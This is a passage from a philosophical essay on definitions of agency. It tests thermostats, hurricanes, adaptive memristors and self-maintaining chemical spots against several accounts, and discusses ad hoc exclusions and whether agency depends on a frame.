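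This is awkward, since they want to identify agents partly because an AI system that competently pursues a goal might be dangerous, and a frozen policy may pursue its goal just as competently. They reply that the notion of agency needed to detect goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created the system. That is reasonable if we want to know why a system behaves as it does, but less helpful for classifying the system itself.

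Some frozen policies are also more flexible than this suggests. A policy with a memory could include the instruction to try a control, see what happens and reverse it if necessary. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes large language models as adapting to the course of a conversation without any change to their parameters. It bases its notion of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' definition. A system has functional agency if it generates actions directed at an objective, can represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes.

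Functional agency comes in degrees. A robotic gripper that updates its grip after failures has more than a system that only takes context into account, and people, who can switch strategies, have even more. A thermostat has none, because it responds to temperature but has no model of its own effects and never adapts. But if adjusting to a conversation counts as adapting, a system can adapt by changing only its memory, so we need a way to tell when a change in memory is also a change in policy.

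### Rules that change with use

Kagan and colleagues, who hold that only systems with changeable rules can be agents, define their three classes of information processing with equations. Write I for a system's input, R for its response and T for the transformation that turns one into the other. Leaving out random noise, the classes are:

- Class I: R = αI. The factor α may vary over time, but it doesn't depend on the input.
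- Class II: R = T[I], where T is fixed. T may filter the input, apply a threshold to it or combine it with a memory of earlier inputs.
- Class III: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). Each response helps to determine the transformation that will apply to the next input, and G is the rule for updating it.

The thermostat doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II, perhaps because the latter have a dead band. But even a thermostat without a dead band doesn't satisfy the Class I equation, which makes the response proportional to the input. With that equation, we can calculate the input from the response if we know α. When a heater is on, we can infer only that the room is below the threshold, not whether it is at 50°F or 66°F. Since the paper's description of Class II includes thresholds, both kinds of thermostat seem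 to belong there.

Kagan and colleagues also say a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold belongs in Class I, because it always changes the information in the same way. But if it adjusted the threshold in response to its own past switching, it would appear to satisfy the equations for Class III.

They simulated one system from each class. The first, which they call a thermostatic switch, multiplies its input by one of two factors. It switches between them according to a clock, whatever the input is, so it doesn't do what a real thermostat does. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the past voltages across it. The third is a memristor that also slowly adjusts the strength and baseline of its input according to running averages of its own activity.

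The researchers fed each system a regular wave and plotted its output against its input. The switch produced two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, a sign of memory, while the adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted. They then used a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The adaptive memristor became much more sensitive after about 30 seconds, whereas the ordinary one settled at a constant sensitivity. In a timing test, the switch responded without delay and the ordinary memristor had a small, constant delay, but the adaptive memristor's delay kept growing.

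These measurements might help researchers recognise a changing rule in a system they didn't build, such as a culture of living neurons. But they can't show that a changing rule has anything to do with agency, since the researchers built the change into the third system. The adaptive memristor adjusts itself to bring its average activity towards a preset target, much as a thermostat brings a room towards a set temperature. In the simulation, its output doesn't affect its later input, so it can't be adjusting to its output's effects. It therefore belongs to Class III but fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

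### A thermostat that learns

We can design a thermostat that passes. It keeps two averages of how fast the room's temperature changes, one for the last 60 minutes in which the heater was on and one for the last 60 minutes in which it was off. A higher "on" average indicates that the heater warms the room, so the thermostat runs it when the room is too cold. If the "on" average is lower, the thermostat runs the heater when the room is too hot.

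On a winter day, the room might warm by 0.2°F a minute with the heater on and cool by 0.1°F a minute with it off. Now we reverse the heater, so that the room cools by 0.4°F a minute when it is on. The heater comes on at 67°F, and at first this thermostat makes the same mistake as an ordinary one. But new readings gradually replace the old ones in the "on" average. After 30 minutes, half the readings are new, and the average is

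(0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.1,

the same as the "off" average. A minute later it is lower, so the thermostat reverses its rule and turns the heater off. The room has cooled to about 55°F by then, and the thermostat has no way to warm it, but it has stopped making matters worse. On a hot day, it would use the reversed heater to cool the room to 68°F.

The device adapts without help from its designer. If we disconnected the heater, the two averages would differ only because of the weather, so changing how the heater worked would no longer affect the rule. The thermostat arguably meets Dretske's condition, because its cold reading comes to control the heater as a result of what happened when the heater ran. Someone designed the procedure for comparing averages, much as evolution shaped the dog's ability to learn. The thermostat also resembles a Class III system, although the equation for that class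 updates the rule from the output alone, while this device also needs to register what followed the output.

Not all learning would make a thermostat an agent. A thermostat that learned when a family was usually out would change its schedule, but it would still run a reversed heater whenever the family was home and the room was cold, because it would have learned about the family and not about the effects of its own actions. A thermostat that learned how long the house took to warm up is a harder case. It would start earlier if the boiler became weaker, but it would not adapt to a reversed heater. Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm draws an arrow if any pair of interventions makes a difference, so this modest ability could be enough to make the thermostat an agent.

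Many people will think that comparing two averages isn't enough to make a thermostat an agent. They can still accept adaptation as a necessary condition, just as Kagan and colleagues treat a changeable rule as necessary. Miehling and colleagues suggest what else might be needed by distinguishing autonomy in choosing the means to a goal from autonomy in setting the goal. The thermostat learns how to keep the room at 68°F, but the householder chooses that temperature.

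### State or rule

One could also deny that the learning thermostat ever changes its rule, since it always compares two averages and acts on the result. On this description, the averages are part of its state, like the position of the switch in an ordinary thermostat, and only the state changes. We could describe a mouse the same way by treating everything it has learned as part of its state and the laws governing its brain as its rule.

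Kagan and colleagues face this difficulty with their memristors. They say the ordinary memristor's rule is fixed, even though its resistance varies, because the equations governing its internal state stay the same. But the equations governing the adaptive memristor's adjustments also stay the same. The more important difference seems to be that these adjustments happen much more slowly than the changes of state they influence. By this standard, the learning thermostat's direction of control is part of its rule, because it normally stays the same while the temperature and switch change many times.

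Kenton and colleagues separate rules from states by considering repeated trials. In one example, a program repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its policy on the second trial depends on what it chose and received on the first. If we leave out the details of the first trial, we get a direct arrow from the way rewards work to the program's policy. Dividing behavior into trials is natural for a mouse that we put on the ice again and again, but a thermostat runs continuously. Whether the learning thermostat changes its rule therefore depends on how we choose to model it. If each hour is a trial, it changes its rule between trials, but if the whole winter is a single trial, the reversal is just one step in a fixed procedure.

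A hurricane also has features that change slowly and affect how it responds. Its winds can churn up cold water, so that the same wind later brings in less heat. The water might count as part of the surroundings, but the eye is part of the storm, and a wider eye could change how strongly the wind responds to a given amount of heating. If a slow change that alters faster responses counts as a change of rule, then the storm's own activity changes its rules and the hurricane belongs in Class III. This wouldn't make it an agent, since being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient, but the condition would no longer exclude it.

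The second check for a terminal arrow gives a better reason to exclude the hurricane. If the sea supplied heat at a rate that didn't depend on the wind, increasing the supply would still change the storm's winds and eye, because the heat affects them directly. The mouse, by contrast, would stop responding to the position of the cheese if its choices had no effect. So even if we call a change in the storm's structure a change of rule, it doesn't happen because of the effects the winds will have. The same applies to a tornado that changes shape as its parent storm weakens, since it would presumably do so even if its winds had no effect on the storm.

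## Self-maintenance and the origin of a system's norms

The learning thermostat works out how to keep a room at 68°F, but that temperature matters only to the householder. Some philosophers and biologists conclude that an agent's goals must come from the way it keeps itself in existence. This gives a clear reason to exclude thermostats from the class of agents, but it makes hurricanes harder to exclude because they keep themselves going.

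### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so nobody else has to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself, at least some of the time, changes how it and its environment affect each other.
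- Normativity: it does so according to a norm that its own organisation generates, so it can succeed or fail by that norm.

They argue for the first condition by pointing out that a pen, a lamp and a table make up a "workplace" only because someone uses them together. If agents also needed an observer to pick them out, that observer would be an agent who needed another observer, and so on without end.

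Asymmetry is harder to define. We might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird takes most of its energy from the wind, and gliding towards a target still seems to be an action. We might instead look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for almost the whole drop. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a change in the conditions of the interaction. Write S for the system's state, E for the environment's state and Q for all the conditions that shape how they interact. Then

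dS/dt = F_Q(S, E),

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E),

Δp = H_T(S), where p is some part of Q.

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the rate of change on each side depends on both sides. The third is asymmetrical because, during some interval T, the system's own state changes some of the conditions, p. When the diver jumps, her muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down.

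The third condition excludes movements that come from the system but have no goal, such as the tremors of Parkinson's disease. A cell undergoing passive osmosis may benefit from it, and a kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but neither qualifies as an agent because neither is the source of the change. Of the five cases that Barandiaran and colleagues compare, only a bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, and a gas in a container meets none.

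They then describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three features. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also change its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes. The constant risk of running down, called precariousness, is the source of the norms, because some conditions allow the network to continue and others end it, whatever anyone else wants. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran draws the contrast with physics more generally, saying that in agents norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria.

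### Which condition each system fails

The 2009 conditions give the following results for our three systems.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Its own norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails: its parts last without one another | Arguably passes: it switches the heater | Fails: the householder sets the target |
| Hurricane | Arguably passes: its processes sustain one another | Fails: it doesn't adjust its exchange with the sea to make up for a shortage | Arguably passes: some conditions keep it going and others end it |
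| Tornado | Doubtful: the parent storm does much of the work | Fails: the parent storm controls the supply of rotation | Doubtful, for the same reason |

Whether the thermostat fails on individuality depends on what we count as a process. The regular cycle of heating and cooling needs the sensor, the switch and the heater to work together. But if the switch jams in the "on" position, the cycle stops while the heater keeps heating and the sensor keeps sensing. The earlier thermostat, with a capsule that cracks in a frost, is breakable but not precarious. Frost can destroy it, but in a mild room it would last for years without anything rebuilding it.

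Whether the thermostat meets the asymmetry condition is less clear. Switching the heater on changes how heat flows into the room, but we could treat the heater's state as one more variable in the first two equations rather than as a condition that the third equation changes. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of this distinction is incomplete. The thermostat fails the other two conditions anyway.

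The hurricane is the opposite case. Its winds, evaporation, condensation and low central pressure sustain one another. When the wind weakens, the storm takes in less heat, though it can still recover over the same sea. If the sea has cooled, however, the storm does nothing to increase its intake, whereas a bacterium that is short of food can change how it swims. The hurricane is more like the kitten, because when the surrounding winds carry it over warm water, it benefits from a movement it didn't bring about.

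If norms come from precariousness alone, landfall is bad for a hurricane in much the same thin sense in which cold is bad for a kitten. This may seem strange, and Bedau denied that a vortex has interests. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd needs to explain what else norms require.

A tornado's low pressure and rotation support each other, but the updraft and most of the spin come from a storm that would continue without the tornado. The definition allows a system to depend on outside processes, as a plant depends on the sun. Still, the less a system does to maintain itself, the weaker the case for treating it as a separate individual.

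### The case for the hurricane

Abbott defines an entity as a persistent region of reduced entropy, or roughly a patch of lasting order. Some entities, such as stones, last because they are at an energy equilibrium, while others need a continual supply of energy. A hurricane lasts for days and draws in its own energy, so it fits the description of an autonomous entity that is "neither biological nor social" at least as well as anything else in nature.

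The philosopher Mark Bickhard's account of self-maintenance supports a similar conclusion. His standard example is a candle flame, which keeps itself hot enough to burn, melts the wax that feeds it, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. The flame therefore helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist. For Bickhard, the flame's heat has a function because the flame depends on it. A hurricane's winds would have a function for the same reason.

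Virgo (2016), in *Towards an enactive origin of life*, suggests using dissipative structures as "model organisms", much as biologists use fruit flies. Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2013), in *Motility at the Origin of Life*, identify three features that hurricanes share with organisms. Both are dissipative structures. Both are precarious, because enough damage ends the activity that maintains them. Both are also individuated, because their own processes keep them in one place, whereas a gas needs a container. If these features are what give an organism its individuality and norms, it would be arbitrary to deny the hurricane individuality and norms of its own.

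One way to exclude hurricanes is to require that an agent have a physical barrier. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) includes this requirement in the first of its eight criteria, all of which come in degrees. A barrier shelters a system from outside forces and allows it to respond to information. For example, when a chemical touches the outer part of a receptor in a cell's membrane, the part inside the cell changes shape. A hurricane has no such barrier, and wind shear can disrupt it from top to bottom.

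Froese and colleagues reply that even modern cells are quite porous, and that differences in chemical concentration can hold a system together without a wall. They seem right that individuality doesn't require a wall. But Potter and Mitchell's point about receptors still holds, because a hurricane has nothing that keeps the outside out while turning contact with it into a signal.

### Closure of constraints

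Perhaps organisms differ from storms in having many distinct parts that maintain one another. Montévil, Moreno, Mossio and Bich have developed this idea under the name closure of constraints. C is a constraint on a process over a period τ if the process would go differently without C and the relevant features of C stay the same over τ. For example, a pipe constrains the flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction because it speeds the reaction up and is unchanged at the end.

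Over longer periods constraints wear out, and something has to replace or repair them. A set of constraints is closed if each depends on another member of the set for its upkeep, and each contributes to the upkeep of another. A very simplified cell has two:

- enzymes → speed up the reactions that make the material for → the membrane;
- the membrane → holds in the ingredients from which the cell makes → enzymes.

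A cell's constraints depend on one another in a circle, but the cell still needs food and energy from outside. A thermostat also has constraints, since its wires and switch channel the current, but neither makes or repairs the other.

In a hurricane, the obvious candidates for constraints are the eyewall, which channels rising air, and the inflow, which channels moist air towards the eyewall. The eyewall lasts much longer than the 40 minutes or so that air takes to rise through it, so it can count as a constraint on that air. Condensation in the eyewall keeps the central pressure low, which maintains the inflow, and the inflow supplies the vapour that maintains the eyewall. Described this way, the hurricane appears to maintain itself just as the cell does.

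The inflow and the eyewall may be one constraint rather than two, because they are parts of a single current that runs in along the sea surface and then turns upward. Closure theorists usually say that a simple dissipative structure has one large pattern that acts on its surroundings and so helps to maintain itself. Froese and colleagues quote a definition under which a self-maintaining system is differentiated only if it produces distinct, localisable structures that each make "a specific contribution" to the whole. They also quote the complaint that simple dissipative structures are "all or nothing", because removing a component may destroy the pattern but can't adjust it.

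A hurricane has very little closure, if any. Its wider circulation can outlast a particular eyewall, which suggests that the two are separate to some extent. In a strong hurricane, a second ring of cloud sometimes forms outside the eyewall and intercepts the moist air. The old eyewall then dies away and the storm continues with the new one. But a storm has only a few regions of the same moving air, while a cell has thousands of kinds of molecule doing different jobs.

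A tornado does worse on this test. Its rotating column channels air inward near the ground, and this inflow helps to maintain the rotation, so at least one of the tornado's constraints helps to maintain itself. But the mesocyclone and the updraft do far more to maintain the tornado than it does to maintain them, so adding them to the list doesn't produce a set of constraints that maintain one another.

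In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) distinguish teleological from merely structural self-organisation by two features, internal coarse-graining and downward causation. Roughly, the system must form a simplified summary of its own state, and that summary must influence the system's parts. A loose reading could count storms as teleological. In a hurricane, the air pressure at the sea surface depends on the weight of the air above, so it summarises the warmth of the whole column in one number, and it also drives the winds. To exclude the hurricane, we would have to explain why this pressure is not a summary that the storm makes of itself.

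### Regulating the exchange

If closure leaves only a difference of degree, the distinction depends more on the second half of the 2009 definition, which requires a system to regulate its exchanges with the environment as well as depend on them. Cells, for example, pump ions across their membranes, and without some such control the water flowing in could burst them. Bickhard similarly distinguishes a candle flame, which can maintain itself in only one way, from a bacterium, which can keep swimming when the sugar around it increases and tumble to change direction when it decreases. He calls the bacterium recursively self-maintaining, because it switches between ways of maintaining itself as conditions change.

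Barandiaran and colleagues add that the regulation must come from the system as a whole. If one part regulated the rest by a norm that stayed fixed whatever the system's state, it would act like an outside constraint. Attaching a thermostat to a flame would therefore not create an agent. But organisms also contain some fairly rigid regulators, and the definition doesn't say how much a regulator's target must depend on the rest of the body.

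This requirement is the best reason so far for denying that hurricanes are agents. It also explains why the kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it, so it is useful beyond weather systems. But some simple physical systems seem to come closer to regulation than a hurricane does.

### Beads that collect charge

Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, describe two such systems. The first consists of metal beads in a dish of shallow oil. An electrode hangs above the oil, and a grounding ring lies in the dish. When the researchers apply a high voltage, electrical forces pull the beads into branching strings, or "trees", that stay in contact with the ring. Charge builds up on the surface of the oil, and the trees move through the dish and collect it. The current through a tree creates the forces that hold it together, so a tree helps to maintain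 itself by moving to where there is more charge.

When the researchers broke up the trees with an insulating rod, the beads formed new ones. The new trees often had different shapes but carried about the same current. Kondepudi and colleagues measure this recovery by the rate of entropy production, V × I / T, where V is the voltage, I is the current and T is the temperature. The voltage was fixed and the temperature hardly changed, so the rate rose and fell with the current. When a disturbance reduced the current, the trees also moved in a coordinated way as the current recovered.

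The beads also take on different roles. Those at the tips collect charge, those with two neighbours pass it on, and those with three form branches. These roles seem to answer the objection that dissipative structures have no distinct functions, although the beads are interchangeable and any of them could have ended up at a tip. The beads also remain beads when the power is off, so only their arrangement is precarious.

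The second system consists of irregular pellets of benzoquinone, a chemical that slowly dissolves in water. As a floating pellet dissolves, it changes the surface tension around it, which pushes it across the surface. Several pellets tend to gather into a "flock" that drifts towards water with less dissolved benzoquinone. Flocks also moved towards a hot probe and away from a cold one. In another experiment, the researchers put iron-containing material into one pellet and held a magnet above the dish, high enough that it would only slightly affect a single pellet. The entire flock moved under the magnet and stayed there.

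Kondepudi and colleagues call both systems end-directed because they tend towards states that produce entropy faster. They also say that the systems' functions are intrinsic, while a machine's come from its maker or user. But they note that not every system tends towards faster entropy production. For instance, a resistor at constant voltage heats up, which raises its resistance and lowers its entropy production. For the pellets, producing entropy faster also isn't the same as self-maintenance, because fresher water keeps a flock moving but dissolves the pellets sooner. If a flock had norms based on its own survival, it is unclear whether moving to fresh water would count as success or failure.

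### Spots that move

Froese and colleagues studied a simulated chemical system that has no solid parts at all. Two chemicals spread over a surface. A is food, which enters at every point, faster where its concentration is lower. B makes more of itself by consuming A, in the reaction A + 2B → 3B, and decays into waste. If a and b are the concentrations of the two chemicals, then

∂a/∂t = D_A ∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a),

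∂b/∂t = D_B ∇²b + ab² − kb.

The first term in each equation describes spreading, and the ab² terms describe the reaction, which uses up A and makes B. The last terms describe the supply of food and the decay of B. For some values of r and k, separate spots form. In the middle of a spot, the reaction produces B as fast as it spreads outward, and at the edges B decays. A spot can persist in conditions where it would never have appeared by itself. Froese and colleagues take this as a sign that the spot produces some of what it needs.

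The researchers added and removed chemicals near the spots with a virtual pipette. Spots moved towards added food, and a spot that received too much split in two. Spots moved away when the pipette removed their ingredients, so the researchers could chase them around the surface, but a pipette that came too close too fast killed them. A spot moves because B grows faster on the side with more food.

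These movements all need an uneven environment. Froese and colleagues tried two changes to get spots that moved by themselves. In the first, waste slowed the reaction, so the spots moved away from their own waste and left a trail of it. One spiralled into an area full of waste and soon disappeared. In the second, they added a chemical C that feeds on B. C settles behind a spot like a tail and uses up the B there, so the spot keeps moving forward with the tail following, even on a uniform surface.

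The tail is a parasite, and in undisturbed conditions the tailless spots crowded out the tailed ones. The researchers then removed the food from a randomly chosen square on one side of the surface every 1,000 time units. On that side the tailed spots survived, because they reached the cleared areas faster once food had returned. Froese and colleagues use this result to answer the "all or nothing" objection, because the tail is a distinct part that helps in some environments and that the spot can live without.

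This answers the complaint well, but it falls short of closure because the spot doesn't depend on the tail, even though the tail depends on the spot for its food. The tail improves the survival of a population of spots, but an individual spot may gain nothing from it.

The ordinary spot is in some ways more troubling for the account, because it maintains itself and goes where the food is. It does more than a hurricane, which goes where the surrounding winds take it. Whether the spot regulates anything depends on whether we require a separate mechanism for regulation. A bacterium has one, since its sensors and rotating tails are distinct from the chemistry that builds its body. In the spot, growing and moving are the same process. Froese and colleagues accept, for a similar reason, that spots may not meet strict criteria for agency, and say that living things adaptively regulate their own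 maintenance in a way that other dissipative structures don't. But if we don't require a separate mechanism, it is hard to deny that the spot meets the 2009 definition.

### Autonomy without agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson avoid a single yes-or-no verdict by separating four things that other accounts tend to run together:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates the constraints that make it up, while matter flows through it.
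- Goal-directedness: it tends to maintain the conditions in which it can continue to exist.
- Agency: it changes its exchanges with the environment in anticipation of what may happen, through its own organisation.
- Open-endedness: it can remake what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

To order these, they start with a diagram of a self-producing system, in which some relations stand for making parts and others for assembling them. They then delete relations and see which capacities remain. A diagram ranks above another if it keeps all of the other's relations and more. If each keeps a relation that the other lacks, neither ranks higher, so the result is a partial order. They stress that this order isn't a sequence of steps that evolution followed.

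This helps with our three systems, which are hard to rank. A hurricane maintains itself a little but anticipates nothing. A thermostat that uses a weather forecast anticipates cold nights but regenerates none of its parts. Each has something the other lacks, so we don't need to decide which is closer to being an agent. Neither is an agent by López-Díaz and Gershenson's definition. The feeding spots don't meet it either, because they respond to the food around them now and not to future conditions.

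López-Díaz and Gershenson think that accounts based on self-stabilisation, in which they include the 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, are too permissive because storms and thermostats also show stable behaviour. This is hardly fair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who require the norm and the regulation to come from within the system. The real disagreement is about anticipation, since a cell that pumped out ions only after they had built up would meet the 2009 definition but might fail the 2026 one.

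All these definitions are difficult to apply precisely. Ohmura and colleagues report that in 2016 McGregor criticised the three conditions as hard to formalise and proposed using Dennett's intentional stance instead. *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* addresses this difficulty by comparing several formal theories, including the free energy principle, integrated information theory and dynamical systems theory, against the three conditions in one notation. It adopts an "as-if" stance, which is less committed than the 2009 paper to the idea that agency is intrinsic to a system.

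The theories cover different conditions. Integrated information can be used to test for individuality, because it defines a system's border by the system's own causal connections. Under the free energy principle, the states a thing tends to return to could serve as its norms, but pebbles have such states too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability is closer to precariousness, though a scientist has to choose how to measure viability. An "as-if" reading makes the conditions easier to formalise, but it gives up the claim that the cell's norms are its own regardless of the observer, which was supposed to separate the cell from the thermostat.

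### Made things

Critics may suspect that the account is an indirect way of excluding artefacts because people made them, and some of its supporters do appeal to origins. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue from the history of life, including the need to find food and avoid being eaten, that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. They say that any agency machines seem to have reflects that of the people who built them.

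The account would be hard to defend if it disqualified a system merely for being designed. Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule and it swam towards sugar. It would be odd to deny that it was an agent while granting agency to an identical bacterium that had grown from a parent cell.

The 2009 definition doesn't have this consequence, because it refers only to how a system is organised now. The assembled bacterium would pass, since its processes would maintain one another once they were running. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that agents needn't be alive. A thermostat assembled by lightning striking a scrapyard would have no designer, but it would still fail, because its parts would do nothing to maintain one another. López-Díaz and Gershenson contrast the thermostat, whose function a user or designer assigns, with the organism, but they don't treat this contrast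 as enough to separate every organism from every machine.

On this account, a robot that learned, planned and carried out complicated tasks would not count as an agent if nothing it did helped to sustain the processes that made it up. The thermostat is ruled out for the same reason, but many people would call that robot an agent more readily than they would a bacterium. For Barandiaran and colleagues, however, the processes in the network needn't be chemical, and could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. A robot might then qualify, even if its body was never at risk, if its habits lasted only as long as it kept practising them and it adjusted its behaviour in ways that kept them going.

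## Principled and ad hoc exclusions, and the choice of frame

Critics may object that a condition added to a definition of agency to exclude thermostats or storms does nothing else. Mathematicians had a similar problem with the formula V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. They had believed that it held for every solid with flat faces. A cube fits the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

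In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) distinguished several responses to such counterexamples. One, "monster-barring", rejects the counterexample, for instance by denying that a picture frame is a proper solid. Another accepts the counterexample and restricts the claim. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the restriction in this case picked out a useful class, the solids we could deform into a sphere. A picture frame isn't one of them because it has a hole, and we can see the hole without counting corners. So a condition can be good even if someone introduced it only after meeting a counterexample.

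### When a clause is ad hoc

Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, explains the difference with an example about bread. Suppose our theory is that all bread nourishes. In August 1951 at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. We could say that all bread nourishes except the bread in that village that month. This is true but ad hoc, because it doesn't explain why that bread was different. If we say instead that the bread contained ergot, a poison, and that poisoned bread doesn't nourish, we exclude the same loaves for a reason. For Smid, a solution is ad hoc if it fails to explain how the problem arose or has no good explanation behind it, provided it is reasonable to ask for one.

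To judge whether a hypothesis is ad hoc, Schindler asks in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* whether the theory it is added to, or accepted background knowledge, gives us a good reason to believe it. From the Earth, Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the sun. Ptolemy's followers had to stipulate this by fixing the centre of the planet's small circle on the line between the Earth and the sun. In Copernicus's system it follows from the fact that Venus's orbit lies inside the Earth's. Similarly, an account on which goals come from self-maintenance excludes the thermostat without an extra clause. An account that counted all feedback as agency "except in household appliances" would be more like Ptolemy's, because it would have to stipulate the exclusion.

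For definitions of agency, we can turn these ideas into three tests:

- Reason: we can justify the clause by what it is to act towards goals, without mentioning the unwanted case.
- Sorting: the clause gives the right answer in other cases, such as people, dogs and stones.
- Checking: we can find out whether a system satisfies the clause without first deciding whether it is an agent.

The requirement that an agent be alive fails the reason test. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that treating agency as a primitive property of living things risks a kind of vitalism, unless one explains how agency could emerge from simpler matter. A defender might explain that living things have goals because they maintain themselves, but then the condition is self-maintenance, and a machine might meet it.

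Requiring agents to be complex does not separate them from non-agents. A hurricane has far more interacting parts than a bacterium, and a thermostat with a touchscreen and a million lines of code may still just compare a temperature with a number. Requiring the kind of complexity that agents have would be circular, because we would need to know which systems are agents before we could apply the requirement.

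The condition that an agent "must not be weather" is easy to check, but being weather has no obvious connection with lacking goals. The condition also fails to exclude a candle flame or the vortex in a draining bath. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, discusses Forster and Sober's suggestion linking simplicity with not being ad hoc. The weather condition is very simple but still ad hoc, so simplicity isn't enough to make an exclusion principled.

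Making the clause more general wouldn't justify it either. Smid's example is the rule that every predicate defines a set except where this leads to a contradiction, which covers every paradox of that kind without explaining any of them. The rule "Whatever regulates itself is an agent, except where this sounds absurd" has the same fault.

### Four choices made in advance

Before we can check any clause, we have to say where the system ends, which variables describe it, and what would count as its goal or as a change in its behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, call these choices a reference frame. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on the frame:

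- Boundary: a system must be separate from its surroundings, but we can usually draw the line in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the world.
- Source of action: a system must originate what it does. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't originate its fall, whereas a bird originates the flapping of its wings. But a causal model identifies a source only among the variables that we put into it.
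- Goal: a system must have one, but we can describe anything with outputs as if it did. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- Adaptation: a system must adjust what it does in the light of its goal. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is also relative to a frame, since it requires all four conditions. They repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary". They present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work.

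### From several frames to any frame

The argument shows that we have to make choices, but it doesn't follow that those choices are arbitrary. Boundaries are the clearest example. A car weighs more with its driver than without, so the weight depends on where we draw the boundary, but it isn't arbitrary, because each boundary picks out a different thing to weigh. Similarly, a thermostat and a thermostat with its designer are two systems, and one may be an agent while the other isn't. Abel and colleagues anticipate that boundaries may seem a special case, and say that their argument doesn't rest on them alone.

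Some choices of variables are better than others. A model that left out the wrecking ball might make the wall look like the source of its own fall, but it would also predict that the wall would fall if we took the ball away, which we can test and find false.

Adaptation is harder, because the line between a change of state and a change of rule is unclear. But Abel and colleagues quote a remark by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh that suggests a solution. He thought the important question was what a system is adaptive to, rather than whether it is adaptive. An ordinary thermostat adapts to the temperature but not to a reversed heater, and both facts hold in every frame. We still have to decide which kind of adaptation agency requires, but we can justify that decision by what agency is supposed to explain.

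Abel and colleagues illustrate the remaining issue, goals, with a broken thermostat that always outputs a setting of 20 degrees. We could describe it as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. If the goal is just to give that output, the description predicts exactly what "it is stuck" predicts, so the goal adds nothing. If the goal is a room at 20 degrees, we should expect the device to respond differently when the room is already too warm, but it won't.

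Abel and colleagues know that principles such as simplicity can rule out empty goals, but they treat any such principle as a further commitment that we bring from outside. All reasoning from evidence requires such a commitment. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements of a planet's position. We need some principle to choose among them, but we don't conclude that the planet's path is arbitrary.

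### Ranking frames

Kagan and colleagues reject the frame-dependent view in a footnote because, they say, it makes agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system, so agency could not be an objective feature of anything. This is more an unwelcome consequence of the view than a mistake in it, and some researchers accept that consequence. McGregor and colleagues, for example, treat descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs as an optional perspective that an observer can adopt, not an inherent property of the system.

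Making agency relative to a frame may also be less of a problem than Kagan and colleagues suggest. Whether a lamp is to the left of a book depends on where one stands, but not on what anyone thinks. Agency could also be a matter of fact once we have stated the frame. Kagan and colleagues' own classes need a frame too, since someone has to decide what counts as the input and whether a device's changing resistance belongs to its state or its rule.

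A middle position is that we can rank frames by how well they let us predict. Abel and colleagues suggest developing Dennett's intentional stance into a principle for doing this, and they call comparing such principles an important direction for research. Orseau and colleagues already provide part of what such a principle would need, a method for calculating how much better one type of description predicts a record than another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also builds on Dennett's idea. It defines a graded measure of goal-directedness that we can calculate for a single known goal, a class of possible goals or a chosen set of variables.

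Predictive gain can't rank every pair of frames. We predict when the switch will close if we draw the boundary around the thermostat's box, but how the indoor temperature will respond to the weather if we draw it around the heated house. To compare the two frames, we would have to use both to predict the same record. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a clearly identified system from the start. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* lists the choice of system among the commitments made before any interpretation.

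Two frames can also tie, as they do for the simple thermostat, and observers who know different things may rank them differently. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call agenthood observer-relative, because it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. Ranking therefore rules out describing a rock as an agent that wants to be taken for a rock, but it leaves some real disagreement about borderline cases.

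### Adding one feature at a time

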